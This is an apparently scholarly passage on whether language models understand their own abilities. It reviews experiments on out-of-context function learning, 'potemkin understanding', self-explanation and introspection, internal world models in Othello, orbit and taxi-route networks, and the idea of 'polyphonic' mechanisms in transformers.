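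The researchers fine-tuned the model on 96,000 short computer programs. Each program applied a function with a meaningless name, such as "kwoats", to a whole number between −99 and 98, and the model had to predict the output. There were 19 functions, including adding 14, dividing by 3 and rounding down, and checking whether a number is even. No training example included a description of what any function did. Eleven functions appeared only with single inputs and their outputs. The other eight also appeared in combinations, for example with one function applied to the output of another. They repeated the experiment ten times with new names.

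Suppose "qwyxbb" is the function that subtracts 1. In training, the model learns to answer 44 when the program applies qwyxbb to 45, and −20 when it applies it to −19. It then faces three new requests:

- **State the function.** The model has to write a definition in the programming language Python, and the right answer amounts to *n* − 1. It succeeded about 65% of the time.
- **Invert it.** If the output is −76, what was the input? The answer is −75. The model had only ever gone from inputs to outputs, but it could invert functions too.
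- **Compose it with another function.** If a second function triples its input, what is the result of tripling 5 and then applying qwyxbb? The answer is 14, whereas the reverse order gives 12. On this kind of question, the models did only 6% better than the baseline.

The baseline for composition was the score the model's answers would get if matched with the wrong questions. For definitions, it was how often the model gave the same definition when asked about a different function, so a general tendency to answer "*n* − 1" would not raise a model's score above the baseline.

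The success with inversion is stronger evidence because the model was not trained to invert these functions. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that it applied what it already knew about inverting simple functions. If so, it must have learned from the examples that qwyxbb subtracts 1, in a form it could combine with its existing knowledge of subtraction.

However, the model never gave the right definition for the function that adds 5. It often answered that the function added 1, 2 or 3, as if it had learned that the function adds something small but could not say how much. Treutlein and colleagues don't know why this function was so much harder than subtracting 1, but they mention the functions' meaningless names and noise as possible causes. In a separate experiment, the model could define and invert a function that adds 883, so the size of the number was not the problem. The model also struggled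 to state two-step rules, such as multiplying by −5 and adding 3.

Composition was hard even though the researchers had tried to make it easier by training on combinations of the other eight functions and testing only small inputs. The chaining network had a similar difficulty when the result of one lookup had to feed into another. OpenAI's fine-tuning service gave the researchers no access to the model's internals, so it is unknown whether the cause is the same.

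One version of the experiment showed a clearer gap between doing a task and stating what was learned. The training data mixed the outputs of two functions and named neither. The model learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly, but it did only somewhat better than the baseline, and still poorly, when it had to pick the two functions from a list of five.

The definition *n* − 1 explains why qwyxbb turns 45 into 44. It also describes the rule that the model's answers follow, but not how the model calculates them. The definition would be right whether the model subtracts or combines partial rules like those researchers have found for arithmetic in other models.

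The same internal change could still produce both the predictions and the definition. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that in many experiments of this kind, fine-tuning essentially adds one fixed list of numbers to the model's internal state, which pushes it towards a general concept. When they trained such a list from scratch, it produced the same surprising generalisation. This would explain another result from Treutlein and colleagues, in which models trained on the distances between an unnamed city and other cities then named the city correctly 56% of the time. If the city was Paris, for example, a push towards the concept of Paris would help the model both predict distances and name the city. It is harder to see how one fixed push could by itself work for 19 functions, since each name requires a different rule.

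### Good definitions and bad examples

GPT-3.5 could often apply a function that it could not define. Other models can explain a concept correctly but fail to use it. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, and it correctly said that the first and third lines rhyme, as do the second and fourth. When it then had to complete an ABAB poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". It correctly said no when asked whether the two words rhyme.

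Mancoridis and colleagues use such cases to question how we test language models. An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept. This works for people because they misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule out every common misunderstanding. For example, someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will give the wrong definition and write haikus with the same mistake.

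The argument can be put formally. An interpretation of a concept is a function that labels each relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). Let *c* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every interpretation *h* that a person might have,

if *h*(*x*) = *c*(*x*) for every *x* in *S*, then *h* = *c*.

A model has "potemkin understanding" if its interpretation agrees with *c* on all of *S* but differs from *c* elsewhere. The name refers to the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built to impress Catherine the Great. Mancoridis and colleagues conclude that exams designed for people are valid for language models if the models can misunderstand a concept only in the ways that people do. It is enough that no model passes the exam while misunderstanding the concept, which is a weaker condition.

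To find out how often this happens, they tested seven models on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, 9 ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table shows how often they failed to use a concept after defining it correctly.

| Task | Example | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Is this pair of words a slant rhyme (a near rhyme)? | About 27% |
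| Generate | Write an analogy about friendship that uses dialogue and the word "gravity". | 40% |
| Edit | Complete this haiku, which has a part missing. | 40% |

Mancoridis and colleagues report 0.55 for classification, not 0.27, because they double the error rate so that pure guessing scores 1.

Individual results differed widely from the averages. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it generated or edited examples of psychological biases, while Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every time it had to generate an example from game theory. Some of the game theory requests were demanding. One required a three-by-three payoff table with an exact number of Pareto-optimal outcomes, meaning outcomes where no player could do better without another doing worse, and sometimes all the payoffs had to be different. A student could know what Pareto-optimal means and still make a mistake filling in the table.

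The researchers also checked whether the models were consistent. They asked nine models for examples and non-examples of each concept, then asked each model, in a separate conversation, to classify what it had written. A model with a wrong but stable idea of a concept would still be consistent. On average, the models' classifications contradicted their original answers about 11% of the time. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o, but under 2% for o3-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons in writing before it answers.

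In another test, the models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. Claude correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then rejected its own answer. About 31% of the grades were wrong by the researchers' standard, and o3-mini did no better than the average. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower limit on misunderstanding, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers. But the models also had to grade answers in which they had deliberately put a subtle error, and a model can miss such an error through a lapse of attention even if it understands the concept.

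### Whether the definition was a fair test

Mancoridis and colleagues discuss two objections. One is that a single definition is too little evidence of understanding, since a teacher might also want to see a student apply the concept a few times. They therefore looked at cases in which a model had also classified several examples correctly, and found that it was only modestly more likely to get ten further examples right.

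The other objection is that people might fail the same tasks. The researchers reply with examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. But they report no results from a human comparison group, so their results don't show how much worse the models did than people.

The comparison matters because people who can state an explanation or a definition often can't apply it, like Newman's daughter with the hang-glider. The way the benchmark was labeled also suggests this. For each post from an online forum, three psychologists decided whether the writer showed a particular bias, with the definition of that bias printed above the question. The majority view became the correct answer, so whenever the three disagreed, at least one expert who had the definition in view gave an answer the benchmark counts as wrong.

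This objection weakens the figures for psychological biases, but it doesn't account for the bad rhyme. Almost anyone who can explain an ABAB rhyme scheme and hear that "out" and "soft" don't rhyme would choose another word. But a person would probably try a few endings first, while GPT-4o had to produce the poem word by word. Since it recognised the bad rhyme afterwards, it might have corrected the poem if it had been able to check a draft.

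Queloz and Beckmann object to calling such cases an illusion of understanding. GPT-4o explained the rhyme scheme and recognised a faulty rhyme, so it had some of the abilities that go with understanding. They add that its behaviour can't show why the poem went wrong. The model might lack the circuitry for producing rhymes, or it might have the circuitry but fail to activate it or misapply it, or other mechanisms might override it.

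A list of abilities can describe the case without the word "illusion". GPT-4o could explain the principle and detect a violation of it, but could not reliably apply it. On Hills's account, the failure to apply it reliably rules out understanding. If understanding comes in degrees, as Sliwa thinks, GPT-4o partly understood rhyme schemes.

*CORE* (2025) describes a similar gap in mathematics, involving the rational root theorem, which limits the fractions that can solve certain equations. For example, any fraction that solves 2*x*² + *x* − 3 = 0 must have a numerator that divides 3 and a denominator that divides 2, and the solutions are 1 and −3/2. GPT-4o stated the theorem correctly but applied it incorrectly. The researchers chose the case from exercises that GPT-4o had already failed, so it illustrates the gap but doesn't show how common it is.

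The models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested are also old now. A more recent comparison, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026), looks at reasoning about what other people know. A model might say correctly that a shopper does not know the milk in a sealed carton is sour, yet predict that she will put it back on the shelf. On one set of such questions, a Llama model identified the person's state of mind 99.4% of the time, but was right only 27.5% of the time about what the person would do or whether it was reasonable. On a second set, the gap was never more than 8.5 percentage points, and on a third, a Qwen model was better at predicting or judging actions than at identifying states of mind. The researchers also closed part of the gap by changing the method. So good explanations don't always go with poor application, and each subject needs its own test.

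### Training a model to describe itself

A definition of ABAB or an account of carrying doesn't describe what happens inside the model. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) asked whether models can learn to report that too. They ran experiments on a model to find out what its parts do, then used the results as the correct answers in fine-tuning.

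The simplest task used multiple-choice questions followed by a hint such as "Hint: B". The researchers ran the Qwen3-8B model with and without the hint and recorded whether its answer changed. They then trained a copy of the model to predict the effect of removing the hint. Before training, the model predicted a change for only 8.6% of the questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that the answer changed in about half.

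In the second task, the researchers replaced some of the activations from one sentence with those from another. For example, they might take part of Qwen's internal state as it processes "Rome is the capital of" and insert that part as Qwen processes "Paris is the capital of". The trained copy had to predict whether the output would change, and to what. The table shows how often each model's whole prediction was right.

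| Prediction about Qwen | Qwen, trained | Llama, trained | Qwen, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of removing the hint | 83% | 58% | 9% |
| Effect of swapping activations | 64% | 54% | 5% |

Qwen and Llama received the same kind of training, but Qwen was better than Llama at predicting Qwen's behaviour. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of "privileged access", meaning that a model has an advantage over other models in describing itself.

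The third task was to describe what a pattern of activity in Llama-3.1-8B responds to. If a pattern is active for Tokyo, New York and Paris, a good description is "city names". The researchers inserted the pattern into the describing model as though it were a word. A trained Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with reference descriptions, compared with 70 for Qwen and at most 40 for an untrained Llama. The trained Llama reached at least 71% of its final performance with under 1% of the training data.

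But Llama-3-8B, an earlier version of the same model, scored 77. A much larger Llama model scored only 64, but it reached 74 when the researchers first trained a translation between its internal states and those of the smaller model. Having similar internal states apparently helps, whether or not the model is describing itself. Similarly, a person may predict her twin's reaction well without any access to her twin's thoughts.

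### Whether the computation causes the description

A model can describe itself correctly even if its description doesn't depend on what it describes. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that says it is a transformer because it was trained to say so, without inspecting its own structure. The paper therefore counts a report as introspective only if it is accurate and meets three other conditions. Changing the internal state must change the report, the model must not be able to work out the report just by reading its own earlier output, and it must register the state internally before putting it into words.

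The descriptions that Li and colleagues obtained do not clearly meet these conditions. They kept the original model fixed and trained only the copy, so one network did the computation and another described it. They acknowledge that this is not self-explanation in the strictest sense. When the copy describes an inserted pattern, the description presumably depends on the pattern, but the researchers supplied that pattern themselves. When the copy predicts the effect of a hint, it may rerun something like the original computation, or it may have learned which kinds of question make Qwen follow hints. Qwen's advantage over Llama fits both possibilities, since Qwen also has better information about which questions are hard for it.

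Some critics think beating one other model is too easy a test. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), a sceptical review, describes a proposed stricter test, which requires a model's reports to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same resources or fewer. Some apparent successes fail this test.

The review also discusses an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat or refrigerator to buy. Each person gave different weights to five features. The models' reports of how heavily they had weighted each feature correlated with the real weights at 0.54 and 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match. These reports concern a lasting preference, not how the model reached any one decision. Similarly, according to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026),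 Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned on insecure computer code could describe the code it writes as insecure. A true statement about how a model tends to behave is closer to the definition of qwyxbb than to an account of Claude's addition.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) points out, in discussing earlier work, that even a report that matches an internal state may come from a separate process that happens to agree with it. To rule this out, researchers have to change the state and see whether the report changes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) alters a model's hidden states without changing the visible text, and the model has to report whether something has changed and at which position. The reports followed the alterations, and further interventions identified internal components that influence both parts of the report. This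 is good evidence that an internal state can cause a model's description of it, but the states were artificial disturbances, not steps in a calculation the model had learned.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) comes closer to learned abilities by following a model as it learns to make decisions according to certain preferences, with no training on how to describe them. The model learned to decide well long before it could describe its preferences faithfully. At one point late in training, it scored 0.92 for its decisions and 0.83 for the faithfulness of its reports. Several experiments also suggest that the decisions and the reports depend on the same localised part of the model. If that is right, learning a task can itself enable a model to describe what it has learned.

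None of these experiments involves arithmetic, but researchers could apply the same method to Claude's addition. Replacing the feature for 6 and 9 with the one for 9 and 9 should change the last digit of Claude's answer from 5 to 8. The researchers would then replace that answer with the correct one, 95, so that the text didn't reveal the change, and ask Claude how it had found the last digit. If Claude still said that six and nine make fifteen, its explanation would not depend on that part of the circuit. If it mentioned nine and nine, its explanation would match the calculation it had made, even though it would be wrong about the sum in the prompt.

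## What-if questions put to models of board games, orbits and streets

Someone who understands why a 10-metre flagpole casts a 10-metre shadow can say how long the shadow would be if the pole were 8 metres tall. A researcher can put such a question to a network in two ways. She can describe the changed condition in the input, for example by asking a language model about an 8-metre pole. Or she can find the activations that represent the pole's height, change them from 10 metres to 8, and check whether the network's answer changes to an 8-metre shadow.

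Unlike ablation, an internal edit leaves every component working and changes only the information that later layers receive. But it also requires less of the network, which only has to draw the consequence of a changed condition that the researcher supplies. To answer a what-if question in the input, the network also has to take in the new condition and work out what else changes with it.

Internal edits are useful for networks that cannot take what-if questions as input, such as the addition network. For example, if a network reads only lists of game moves, researchers can still change its internal representation of a disc's colour.

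### Changing a disc on an internal board

In Othello, two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small transformer, Othello-GPT, that learned to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without receiving a picture of the board. Probes could still read the contents of each square from the model's activations. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the probes' error rate was 1.7%, compared with 26.2% for a network with random weights.

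Suppose three squares in a row on an Othello board hold one of the player's own discs, an opponent's disc and nothing. The player can move to the empty square because that traps the opponent's disc. If the first disc belonged to the opponent, this row would no longer make the move legal. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* recounts that when researchers edited Othello-GPT's activations to match a changed board, its predicted moves changed accordingly. The list of moves in the input stayed the same, so the network must have been using its internal board. The original claim was only that the internal board can control the network's behaviour "in certain situations".

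The first successful probes were fairly powerful, so they might have computed the board state rather than read it from the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reduced this worry. It found that the network records each disc as belonging to the current player or to the opponent, not as black or white. Much simpler probes can read the board in this form, and simple arithmetic on the activations can change the network's moves.

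In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), such probes worked even on a single-layer network. But *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* reports that shallow networks do not use the board to choose their moves, so decoding alone would again be misleading. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* repeated the search for an internal board with seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found further support for the hypothesis.

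In Hills's terms, let *p* be the fact that a square is a legal move, and *q* the arrangement of discs that makes it one. The edit replaces *q* with a slightly different arrangement, *q′*, and the network outputs the matching conclusion, *p′*. This resembles Hills's fourth ability, drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. Hills does not require a person to come up with *q′*, so it does not matter that the researcher supplied it. But a person has to interpret the new information, whereas the edit inserts it in a form the later layers can already use.

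The edits also change only the position, not the rules, so they cannot show whether Othello-GPT could work out which moves would be legal if a player had to trap at least two discs. Replacing 71 with 72 to test the addition network had the same limitation.

### Predicting orbits and predicting forces

Different physical laws can fit the same observations. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (2026) gives the example of a planet circling a star at distance 1, where the star's pull is also 1. The pull might weaken with the square of the distance, as in Newton's law, or grow in proportion to the distance, like the pull of a stretched spring. Both laws produce the same circular orbit.

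The two laws lead to different results if somebody holds the planet still at distance 2 and lets go. The pull there is 1/4 under Newton's law and 2 under the other. In the time the original planet takes to cover about a sixth of its circle, the released planet falls to a distance of about 1.9 under Newton's law and 1.1 under the other.

Newton's law gives the force between two bodies with masses *m*₁ and *m*₂ at a distance *r*, where *G* is a constant:

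*F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

It settles what would happen if the distance were half as great:

*Gm*₁*m*₂/(*r*/2)² = 4 × *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*²

Under Newton's law of gravitation, halving the distance between two bodies would make the force between them four times as strong. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network that predicts orbits has learned this law. They had in mind the step from Johannes Kepler, who described the planets' orbits as ellipses, to Isaac Newton, who explained them.

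Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with up to ten planets, and trained a transformer to continue sequences of the planets' positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems with an *R*² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect score. A hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planet had not moved.

The network could output only positions, so Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict forces. They began with our solar system and supplied the correct force for 1% of the observations. They also scaled each planet's forces to a maximum of 1, so the masses did not matter. The network only had to learn the force's direction and how its strength varies with distance, but its predictions were poor.

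They then fine-tuned the network on the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers. They ran the search on five samples of predictions.

| Source | Force is proportional to | Effect of halving the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's law | *m*₁*m*₂/*r*² | Four times the force |
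| Sample 1 | (sin(1/sin(*r* − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/*r* + *m*₂) | Varies erratically with the starting distance |
| Sample 2 | cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)) | None |
| Sample 3 | cos(sin(0.48/*m*₁)) | None |
| Sample 4 | sin(*r* + 8569.2 + 1/*m*₁) | A rise or a fall, depending on the starting distance |
| Sample 5 | cos(cos(*e*^*m*₂)) | None |

Three of the five formulas do not include distance. All the predictions came from the same fine-tuned network, so the formulas should not be read as five laws within it. Probably, the predictions follow no simple law and the search fitted different chance patterns in each sample.

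Vafa and colleagues also tested what they call an oracle, which receives the true masses, positions and velocities and predicts from the two most similar known cases. The search recovered Newton's law from the oracle's predictions in all five samples, which shows that the method can work. The examples were therefore informative enough for a learner that already had the right quantities, but the orbit network first had to extract those quantities from lists of coordinates.

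The network could not have extracted a planet's mass from its orbit. A heavier planet is pulled more strongly but also needs more force to change its motion, so it follows the same orbit as a lighter one around a much heavier sun. The network could therefore predict orbits perfectly without representing the planet's mass.

Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two correct forces from every solar system in the test, so that only the distance varied within each system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies whose masses were similar enough for both to affect the motion. They still recovered a wrong formula, in which the force is proportional to *m*₁/*e*^*r*. Halving the distance from 2 to 1 would multiply this force by 2.7, and halving it from 20 to 10 would multiply it by about 22,000.

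### Whether the failure lies in the network or the set-up

*From Kepler to Newton* (2026) attributes the failure to a lack of helpful built-in assumptions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and used a separate token for each, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. The paper reports that transformers learn a force-based model if the set-up favours smoothness and stability in space and limits their input to recent positions. Given a long record, they instead learn a Keplerian model based on the orbit's overall shape.

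A standard formula for calculating motion in small steps suggests why the length of the record matters:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

A network given only a few recent positions can use this formula if it works out the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. If it has a long record of positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and find the next point on it without calculating any force.

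A Keplerian network could still answer some what-if questions. For example, by Kepler's third law, a planet at half the distance would take about 35% as long to orbit. But Kepler's laws don't predict what would happen to a planet that somebody stopped and released.

*The Observer Effect in World Models: Invasive Adaptation Corrupts Latent Physics* (2026) raises another objection. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so a network that predicts forces badly afterwards may have represented the physics better before. Researchers could avoid this problem by editing activations in the original orbit network. They would look for activations that represent the distance to the sun, halve the distance they encode, and check whether the next predicted position shifts towards the sun as Newton's law requires.

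### What a network carries into new tasks

Vafa and colleagues also devised a general test of what a network carries into new tasks, which they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extend a few examples in one way rather than another. Despite its name, the test does not decode activations. For Othello, it works like this:

1. Assign 0 or 1 at random to every board position.
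2. Fine-tune the network on 100 sequences of moves, each with the label of the board it leads to.
3. Record the labels the network gives to other sequences.
4. Start again from the original network with new random labels, for 100 rounds in all.

Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. If the network generalizes from its examples based on the board, two such sequences should get the same label in every round, while sequences that lead to different boards should often get different labels. Vafa and colleagues scored these two tendencies separately, with 0 for an uninformative network and 1 for a perfect one. A transformer that had learned Othello scored 0.70 for treating the same boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained transformer that received only the fine-tuning scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello gave no advantage on this test.

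The new tasks for the orbit network were simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

The apparent conflict between the Othello result and the experiments on Othello-GPT's internal board may come from the severity of the test. The labels were random, so one board's label could not be used to predict another's. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on more natural questions, such as whether black or white had more discs. The transformer trained on Othello answered that question with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained one. Training on Othello therefore helped the network with other questions about the board, though not with random labels.

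Some networks may also store only as much of the board as they need. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards were often wrong but had the same legal moves as the true boards. This is unsurprising, because the original training rewarded only predicting moves.

Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on three large language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not fine-tune these models, so each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, without saying that these numbers were forces. The models had to fill in the other values. In the published example, the planet moves from about 27 units from the sun to about 25.6, so the force should rise by about 11%. A model that recognised the inverse-square law could have calculated every missing value from one known value.

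Most of the models' predictions were poor. The formulas recovered from them confirmed this, although these formulas were simpler than those from the orbit network. All three models could presumably state Newton's law, so they may have failed to recognise that it applied, or made mistakes in hundreds of calculations. The experiment covered only five solar systems and used models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

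### A taxi model and its street map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) put a what-if question in the input of transformers by forcing a taxi off its route, so that the network had to find a way to the destination from the new position. They trained one network on shortest routes through Manhattan and another on random walks, with each route given as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions. Both networks almost always chose a legal turn, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

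Vafa and colleagues then replaced some of each network's turns with random legal ones. With 1% of turns replaced, the share of valid routes from the shortest-route network fell from 99% to 69%, and with 10% replaced it fell to 8%. For the random-walk network, 97% of routes were still valid when half the turns were replaced.

They also tried to reconstruct the map implied by the random-walk network's routes. The reconstructed map included streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers. To test whether occasional mistakes in using a correct map could explain this, they added random errors to routes from the real map at the same rate. The map reconstructed from those routes was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City".

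Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas dispute this conclusion for the random-walk network in *World Modeling in Transformers*, a September 2026 preprint that Queloz and Beckmann cite as forthcoming. They found a pattern of activity for each intersection, and for 99.6% of intersections they could use these patterns to identify the taxi's location at least 90% of the time.

The network had also learned how streets connect the intersections. When the researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection and gave the network a legal turn, the pattern for the correct next intersection, out of more than 4,000 intersections, grew the most in 77% of cases.

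Their most direct test was an internal edit they call teleportation. Suppose the taxi is just south of its destination, so it should go north. The researchers weaken the pattern for its real location, add the pattern for an intersection just east of the destination, and check whether the network now chooses west. In 200 such tests, the network chose the right direction for the new location 93% of the time. It never did so without the edit, and did so 8% of the time when the researchers used patterns for random intersections.

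Beckmann and colleagues attribute the impossible streets to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map. In the routes used for the reconstruction, the destination was typically 32 moves away at the start, compared with 9 in training. When the taxi has made many moves but is still far from its destination, the signal for its position weakens. The patterns for different intersections overlap, so a wrong one can become the most active, and the network may output a turn that is legal there but not at the taxi's real location. Queloz and Beckmann call this wrong application of a sound map misrecruitment.

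When the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct position after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. This account may also explain why random errors did less damage to the reconstructed map than the network's own errors, which were more likely in conditions that its training almost never included.

Intersections with similar patterns also tend to allow the same turns, so confusing them often does no harm. In later work on Othello, Vafa and colleagues treated grouping by legal moves as a sign that a network had not learned the underlying state. The taxi network shows the same kind of grouping but also contains an accurate map.

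The dispute is partly over what it means to recover a map. Vafa and colleagues say a network recovers a map if its outputs allow all the routes that the map allows and no others. The random-walk network fails that test regardless of what it contains. Beckmann and colleagues show that this failure does not prove that the network's internal map is incoherent.

Their defence does not extend to the network trained on shortest routes. In that network, they could identify the taxi's location with 90% accuracy for only 13% of intersections, and teleportation worked in most tests for only 15%. The original conclusion therefore still looks right for this network, which produced the most impressive ordinary routes.

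Even the random-walk network may have problems other than losing track of the taxi. In a harder detour test, Beckmann and colleagues usually forced the taxi to take the legal turn the network ranked lowest. Strengthening the correct position raised the success rate only from 63% to 72%. The researchers had to supply that position, so the improvement does not count as an ability of the network.

The random-walk network usually chooses the right turn when researchers supply a new location, but it is less reliable when it has to keep track of the location itself. Similarly, a driver with a good street map may lose her place after several diversions but know which way to turn once she is told where she is. Neither test shows whether the network could plan around a closed street, because a forced turn changes the taxi's location without indicating to the network that a street has closed.

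## Whether the abilities must rest on one mechanism

An examiner can test a pupil on a few of the abilities involved in understanding and infer the rest, because people who have some of these abilities usually have the others. Teachers make the same kind of inference from failure when they say that a pupil who can't explain something doesn't really understand it.

Queloz and Beckmann trace this practice to a picture of understanding as one thing in the mind that supports all these abilities. They call this picture "monophonic", or single-voiced, and argue that it works well enough for people but misleads us about language models.

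Even for people, the assumption that these abilities rest on one mechanism is only roughly right. Queloz and Beckmann cite work by Rozenblit and Keil (2002) on people who feel sure they understand a familiar mechanism, then discover how little of it they can explain. But people can often repair such gaps. Someone who half remembers Kepler's laws can use pen and paper to try to predict a planet's position, and revise her ideas until they fit together. The examiner therefore only needs the abilities to occur together reliably, even if they have no single source.

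### Why the inference is less safe for language models

A language model can learn to add from some texts and learn to explain addition from others, and its training does not directly reward agreement between the two. Claude's description of carrying does not match the calculation it performs internally, and GPT-4o explained a rhyme scheme that it then failed to follow.

The design of a transformer also allows such mismatches. Each component's output remains in the residual stream unless a later component cancels it, so several mechanisms can influence an answer without anything reconciling them. Queloz and Beckmann call this condition "polyphony". They compare the transformer to a jury whose members change every day and know the case only from notes that earlier jurors left on a table. Some notes are expert and others are mistaken, nobody presides, and on the last day the jury has to give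 one verdict. The days stand for layers and the table for the residual stream.

They also draw on Millière and Rathkopf (2026), who warn of a human-centred bias in judging models. An examiner with this bias may trust a model to apply a principle because it explained the principle well. She may also conclude from one failure that a model has no relevant ability, when it only lacked the room to compute an answer. Tests designed for humans can still be useful for models, but each result is evidence mainly about the ability being tested.

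Freeborn (2026) calls deep networks' understanding "fractured". Queloz and Beckmann reject the word because it suggests a lost unity, whereas parallel mechanisms can make a model more accurate and more robust. They are right about Claude's addition, where a rough estimate and a separately computed last digit combine to give the correct sum. "Fractured" fits GPT-4o's poem better, because the model's knowledge of rhyme did not prevent the bad line.

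### Sound circuitry, depth and hold

Queloz and Beckmann start with a doctor who asks a model about an unusual case and has to decide whether to trust its diagnosis. She can't tell from a 95% score on a medical benchmark whether this case is like the ones the model gets right. She needs to know whether the process that produced the answer also works for this patient.

They call a process that would justify her trust "sound circuitry". Its internal states correspond to the things that matter for the task, and its steps use the real relations between them. If the model uses the process properly and nothing overrides it, the answers are reliably correct across a stated range of cases. A process can be more or less sound.

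Their medical example comes from Lindsey and colleagues' work on Claude 3.5 Haiku. A woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. Asked which other symptom to check for, Claude suggested visual disturbances. The researchers found that the symptoms in the prompt activated features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, which in turn activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, a sign of bile-duct and gallbladder disorders, which it had also represented as possible diagnoses. This is good evidence that Claude's answer in this case did not depend only on which words often appear together in medical texts, but it does not show how widely the same connections work.

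A model with sound circuitry can still give a wrong answer if it fails to activate that circuitry, applies it incorrectly, or something else determines the output.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| The circuitry is missing | A network has memorised its training sums and has no procedure for others. |
| The circuitry stays inactive | Some of Llama-3's arithmetic rules respond only to a limited range of numbers. |
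| The model misapplies the circuitry | The taxi network has an accurate map but loses track of its position. |
| Other mechanisms outweigh the circuitry | A model contains reliable mechanisms for matching brackets but still gives wrong answers. |
| The model has too little room to compute | A model has to answer at once, without writing out intermediate steps. |

In a 2025 study of bracket matching by Rai and colleagues, strengthening the model's reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%, according to Queloz and Beckmann. The original score reflected the model's performance but was a poor guide to the mechanisms inside it.

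Queloz and Beckmann describe this difference by separating the depth of a model's understanding from its hold. Depth increases with the accuracy and generality of the circuitry, while hold increases with how reliably the model applies that circuitry and how reliably the circuitry controls the output.

Suppose two models each get 70% of a set of sums right. One always uses a rule that works only for small numbers, so its understanding is shallow but consistently applied. The other has a fully general rule that less reliable mechanisms often override, so its understanding is deep but inconsistently applied. The pattern of mistakes might help distinguish them, since the first model should fail mainly on large numbers. Intervention would give better evidence, because weakening the competing mechanisms should help only the second model.

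### When a known circuit stays inactive

A model may have other sound circuitry for addition besides the circuit that researchers have found. If it answers some sums without the known circuit, researchers can conclude that it does not understand those sums only if they have ruled out such alternatives. Queloz and Beckmann call drawing this conclusion without ruling them out the localisation fallacy.

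Their main evidence comes from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which studies the name task that Merullo and colleagues also used. In this task, GPT-2 has to continue a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Chen, Jin and colleagues searched for a small set of connections that could do the task with all the others switched off. They then searched again, with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

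The searches produced one circuit with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289, each less than 4% of the total. Both circuits always preferred the right name. They had 96 connections in common, so their overlap was

96 ÷ (1,158 + 1,289 − 96) = 4.1%.

On eight other sets of test questions, the researchers again found pairs of circuits that did well, with overlaps between 5% and 11%.

These results show that the circuit found by a successful search may not be the only sufficient one. They are weaker evidence that GPT-2 has independent mechanisms that can replace each other. When Chen and colleagues removed only the first circuit, accuracy fell to 46%, about chance, even though 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 connections remained. The 96 connections the circuits share may be especially important, or the rest of the model may interfere with what remains of the second circuit.

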